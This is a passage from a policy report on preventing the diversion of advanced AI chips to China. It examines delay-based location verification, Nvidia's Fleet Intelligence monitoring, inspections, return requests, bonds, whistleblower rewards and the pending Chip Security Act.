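The last assumption conflicts with the budget. Schneider and colleagues thought their programme would cost less than $5 million a year, or under $1,000 per inspection, which would hardly cover a flight to Kuala Lumpur and a hotel. They suggested using the chip companies' existing maintenance networks, which might reduce the cost. Checking many chips at each site would also save money, but inspectors would learn less from each chip. The proposed $5 million is still only about 1% of the $450 million the Trump administration has requested for BIS in fiscal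 2027.

### Location checks by signal delay

Instead of sending an inspector, BIS or Nvidia could ask the chip itself. Recent AI chips contain a unique cryptographic key, which lets them prove their identity over a network. The check takes four steps:

1. A reference server at a known address sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back.
3. The server confirms the signature, which establishes which chip answered, and records how long the reply took.
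4. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be.

*maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2*

Suppose a reference server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip 5 milliseconds after sending it a message. Light covers 300,000 kilometres a second, so the chip is at most 300,000 × 0.005 ÷ 2 = 750 kilometres away. It could be in Kuala Lumpur, roughly 300 kilometres away, but not in Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, which is almost 2,000 kilometres away. A reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds.

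A slow reply is harder to interpret. If a busy network delayed the same chip's reply to 30 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 4,500 kilometres of the reference server, an area that includes both Kuala Lumpur and much of China. Signals in optical fibre travel at only about two thirds of the speed of light and rarely in a straight line, so real delays always exceed the minimum. More reference servers close to where chips are supposed to be would make clear results more common.

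The method is cheap. Avellar and Grunewald cite an estimate of under $1 million to develop the firmware (the low-level software that runs on the chip) and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the reference servers. They rate the method "high" in effectiveness and "not invasive", the best combination of any method they consider. Engineers have already built a rough version for the H100. People can manipulate the measurement, so a good result is strong evidence of location but not proof.

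The rating seems too generous for the smuggling cases known so far. A chip can respond to a location check only when it is installed and connected. The servers in the Super Micro case allegedly went to China in unmarked boxes after delivery, and no reference server could have located them there. BIS could have noticed that hundreds of servers never started responding, but that would have been useful only if somebody had a list of the chips that should be online and the buyer had to explain each missing one within a few weeks. Location checks therefore need a registry almost as much as inspections do. They also don't show who uses a chip, so servers in Malaysia rented by a Chinese company would pass every time.

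### Nvidia's software and its objections

In December 2025 Nvidia presented its own tool, Fleet Intelligence, as an "opt-in, customer-installed" service for monitoring GPUs. A program on each server sends data on temperature, power, errors and usage to Nvidia's cloud. According to Nvidia's May 2026 description, the program can read data but not change the machine's settings, and Nvidia has published its code. The service also checks each chip's identity and configuration cryptographically, but only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips. The H100s and H200s in many of the smuggling cases belong to an earlier generation, so the service can monitor them but not verify them in this way.

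From 30 November 2026, Nvidia requires the previously optional tool for "neoclouds" outside the United States, which are newer cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the tool currently monitors more than 100,000 GPUs. That is about half a percent of a fleet of 20 million. In a statement quoted in Mint's *Nvidia announces expanded national security, export control compliance programs*, Nvidia says the tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their products "for BIS audits". Nvidia will also continue its own checks at customers' sites.

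EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system combines delay measurements with data from the servers, though Nvidia's May description does not mention measuring delays. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not said how it will enforce the requirement or what happens to a customer who refuses. The obvious penalty is to stop supplying that customer, but this would matter little to a front company that already has its servers.

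International Computer Concepts is a US reseller with a new base in Malaysia. Its sales chief, Richard Rudometkin, told Martin he would gladly install the tool if it helped his customers get approval. But he worried about the November rules "vilifying an entire region" and delaying honest buyers who had already passed background checks.

The requirement is a considerable change for Nvidia, which had fought tracking proposals. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs* quotes the company's earlier position: "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products." Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published in August 2025, argued that a built-in way to disable chips would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Its main example was the Clipper Chip, a 1993 US encryption chip with built-in government access,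 in which researchers soon found serious flaws.

This is a strong argument against a remote off switch, because anyone who stole the controls could shut down hospitals and data centres, but a much weaker one against location checks, which only read a signed reply. Nvidia itself accepted monitoring software that customers knowingly install, and Fleet Intelligence is software of that kind, although a neocloud that needs Nvidia's chips has little choice about installing it.

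The industry also objected that tracking might not work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposed requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the legislation, says Nvidia's staff told him otherwise in private technical discussions. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) quotes him recalling their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". Nothing was in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. But Nvidia now intends to verify locations itself, so doubts about feasibility are no longer a convincing reason to do nothing.

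### Inspections, returns and auditors

On-site inspection is the best way to catch a buyer who claims to have servers that are already gone. The obvious danger is a staged visit, like the one in the Super Micro case. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors get the names of the company's representatives in advance, check their identities on arrival, examine labels for tampering and confirm that the machines run. BIS pays for inspections by its own officers, and the exporter or buyer would pay if an audit were a condition of the sale.

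Video inspections cost less. AI can now generate convincing live video of a data centre that doesn't exist, so an auditor might test the feed by asking staff to open a particular rack or hold up a code. Fixed cameras could also film each other, so that anyone interfering with one would appear on another. Avellar and Grunewald rate both kinds of video check "medium".

They rate random return requests "high". BIS would pick a serial number and give the holder 24 to 48 hours to ship the chip to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office, where staff would verify it and send it back. The short deadline makes it hard to fetch a chip from China first, and because the check happens at a US office, the holder cannot stage anything in its own building.

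Return requests should cause little disruption. A study of 1,056 A100s and H100s at a US supercomputing centre found that operators replaced about 0.45% of them each year because of faults. Requesting 5,000 chips from a fleet of 20 million would add another 0.025%, and BIS could lend the holder a spare in the meantime. The replacement rate comes from older hardware, though, and removing a single chip from a dense Blackwell rack may be more disruptive. Embassies would also need secure storage and people who can tell a genuine chip from a relabelled one, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

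Independent auditors could take over much of this work if BIS accredited them, but it has no program for doing so yet. An auditor can compare the seller's records with the buyer's and visit the building, which helps when neither company sees the whole trail. But auditors who depend on the audited company for future business have a reason to be friendly, and one of the Super Micro defendants allegedly arranged for a friendly auditor. To reduce this incentive, BIS could collect the fees from companies and assign auditors at random from the accredited list. It could also have a second auditor repeat a few of the visits.

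These methods mostly confirm what somebody has declared. Avellar and Grunewald recall that international nuclear inspectors in the 1980s concentrated on declared facilities and missed Iraq's secret weapons programme. A chip inspector who found every registered chip would likewise learn nothing about servers that left a US warehouse labelled as adapters.

### Bonds, rewards and authorised importers

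A surety bond could help with shell companies. Before a sale, the buyer would get an insurer to guarantee a sum that the government could collect if the buyer later failed to account for the chips. US importers already post bonds to guarantee their customs duties. Assuming a premium of 2% a year, a bond for the full value of Rimba's $40 million order would cost $800,000 a year. The insurer's money would be at risk, so it would have a stronger reason than the seller to confirm that the data centre exists.

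The less often chips are checked, the larger the bond has to be. Suppose a smuggler could make $20 million by diverting all 800 of Rimba's chips. If BIS spread 5,000 checks evenly over 20 million chips, it would have only about an 18% chance of selecting one of the 800 in a given year, and the bond would have to exceed $110 million to make diversion unprofitable on average. If BIS instead visited half of all new buyers like Rimba, a bond of just over $40 million would be enough. Bonds would therefore work best with inspections aimed at new and poorly known companies, though these companies, including the honest ones, would also find a bond hardest to get.

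Whistleblower rewards address a different break in the trail, where sales staff or forwarders know the truth but the compliance team does not. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people 10% to 30% of what it collects in large cases that their information made possible. On the same terms, somebody who reported the diversion of a $40 million order could earn $8 million to $24 million from the maximum civil penalty of $80 million, which the violator pays. A tip about pallets in a New Jersey warehouse brought down the Gatekeeper network, and many other people must have seen such pallets. But rewards also attract false accusations, which BIS needs staff to investigate. A warehouse worker in Malaysia may also doubt that a US agency can protect them.

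Governments or chip designers could also let only authorised importers bring advanced chips into a country. Investigators could then start with a few companies that have records to show and a valuable authorisation to lose, rather than trace goods through dozens of small resellers. Chips that arrived through anyone else would immediately be suspicious. Excluded resellers would lose business, and customers would probably pay higher prices because they would have fewer sellers to choose from. The system would also fail badly if an authorised company joined the smugglers, as Super Micro's co-founder allegedly did from inside a trusted supplier.

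| Measure | Break in the trail | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Registry | Records scattered among companies | Government for the database; companies for reporting |
| Location checks | Chips that move after installation, or never come online | Chip designer, mostly |
| On-site inspection | Buyer no longer has the servers | BIS, or the exporter or buyer if a licence requires it |
| Random return requests | Staged sites and long gaps between visits | BIS for storage and staff; holder for removal, and for shipping unless BIS refunds it |
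| Accredited auditors | Buyer or sales team controls the evidence | Exporter or buyer, ideally through BIS |
| Surety bonds | Last holder is a shell company without assets | Buyer |
| Whistleblower rewards | Insiders hide what they know | Violator, through fines |
| Authorised importers | Too many small resellers to investigate | Excluded resellers and customers |

None of the measures in the table is designed to identify a Chinese company acting through an independent businessman who keeps every server where he said it would be.

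### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring some of these checks. The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) dates from May 2025, and a House version followed a week later. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised text 42–0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). Huizenga (2026), the main sponsor of the House version, then offered a longer version for the annual defence bill in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*.

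Huizenga's text would require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. Periodic audits at the buyer's site or a location check through a trusted server would count, so the mechanism need not be part of the chip. A US company that keeps continuous control of its chips abroad could instead certify from time to time that it still has them all. Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies.

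If the text became law in late December 2026, the main deadlines would be:

- **July 2027:** Commerce reports to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to propose.
- **September 2027:** It publishes draft regulations.
- **December 2027:** The final rule is due, and exported chips must have a mechanism.
- **December 2028:** Commerce completes its first assessment of stronger mechanisms. It would then have up to two years to require them.

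Commerce could also record each chip's location and current end user, and demand the information it needs from anyone who designs, makes, sells, distributes or guards the chips. This would provide the legal basis for a registry, but the text permits one without requiring it. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) argues that the registry should be compulsory. Rehman also objects that the deadlines are too long and that "periodic" audits need not be random, which would give a dishonest company time to prepare. She says she has no legal experience, but the sampling calculation supports her point about randomness.

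The June text has a weaker reporting requirement than the March version she quotes. Under the March version, the final rule had to make companies tell BIS when a mechanism could not confirm that a chip was still in a permitted place, but under the June text the rule "may include" that duty. If the rule omits it, chips could stop confirming their location without anyone having to report it.

Huizenga's text addresses Nvidia's strongest objection because it does not direct Commerce to require an off switch or hardware changes. Commerce could also waive the requirements if they unduly burdened US competitiveness and the other conditions for a waiver were met. But the text would not apply to chips in the United States, which leaves open the gap that Hao Global used. A smuggler who buys chips there and lies to customs never declares an export that would trigger the requirements.

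A former congressman argues against the bill in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). In 1998 he voted to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts, and he expects chip buyers to do the same. That could happen if tracking makes US chips unreliable or exposes customers' secrets. But his evidence is less relevant to tracking. He cites Huawei's shipments of 572,000 AI processors in China in the first half of 2026, but US rules already keep the best American chips out of that market. A location check on a server in Malaysia is also a much smaller burden than the munitions licence required for satellites.

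Two other bills are advancing alongside the Chip Security Act. The AI Overwatch Act would restrict sales of the most advanced chips to China and give Congress more oversight of exports, and the Match Act would press US allies to limit sales of chipmaking equipment. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the revised Overwatch ban as permanent, but *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) reports a minimum of 18 months. The Overwatch bill's provisions on remote access overlap with the Remote Access Security Act, a separate bill that has stalled in the Senate.

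By 11 November 2026 the Senate's version of the defence bill contained all three measures (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). The House had passed a version without comparable chip restrictions (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*), so negotiators had to settle the difference. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, became the last lawmaker whose approval the three bills needed. Eastland's sources say negotiators made minimal changes and expected to release the final text within days.

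None of the three is law yet. Their chances are good because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but the administration usually lobbies for final changes at this stage. In 2025 Nvidia led a White House-backed campaign that got another chip bill removed from that year's defence package.
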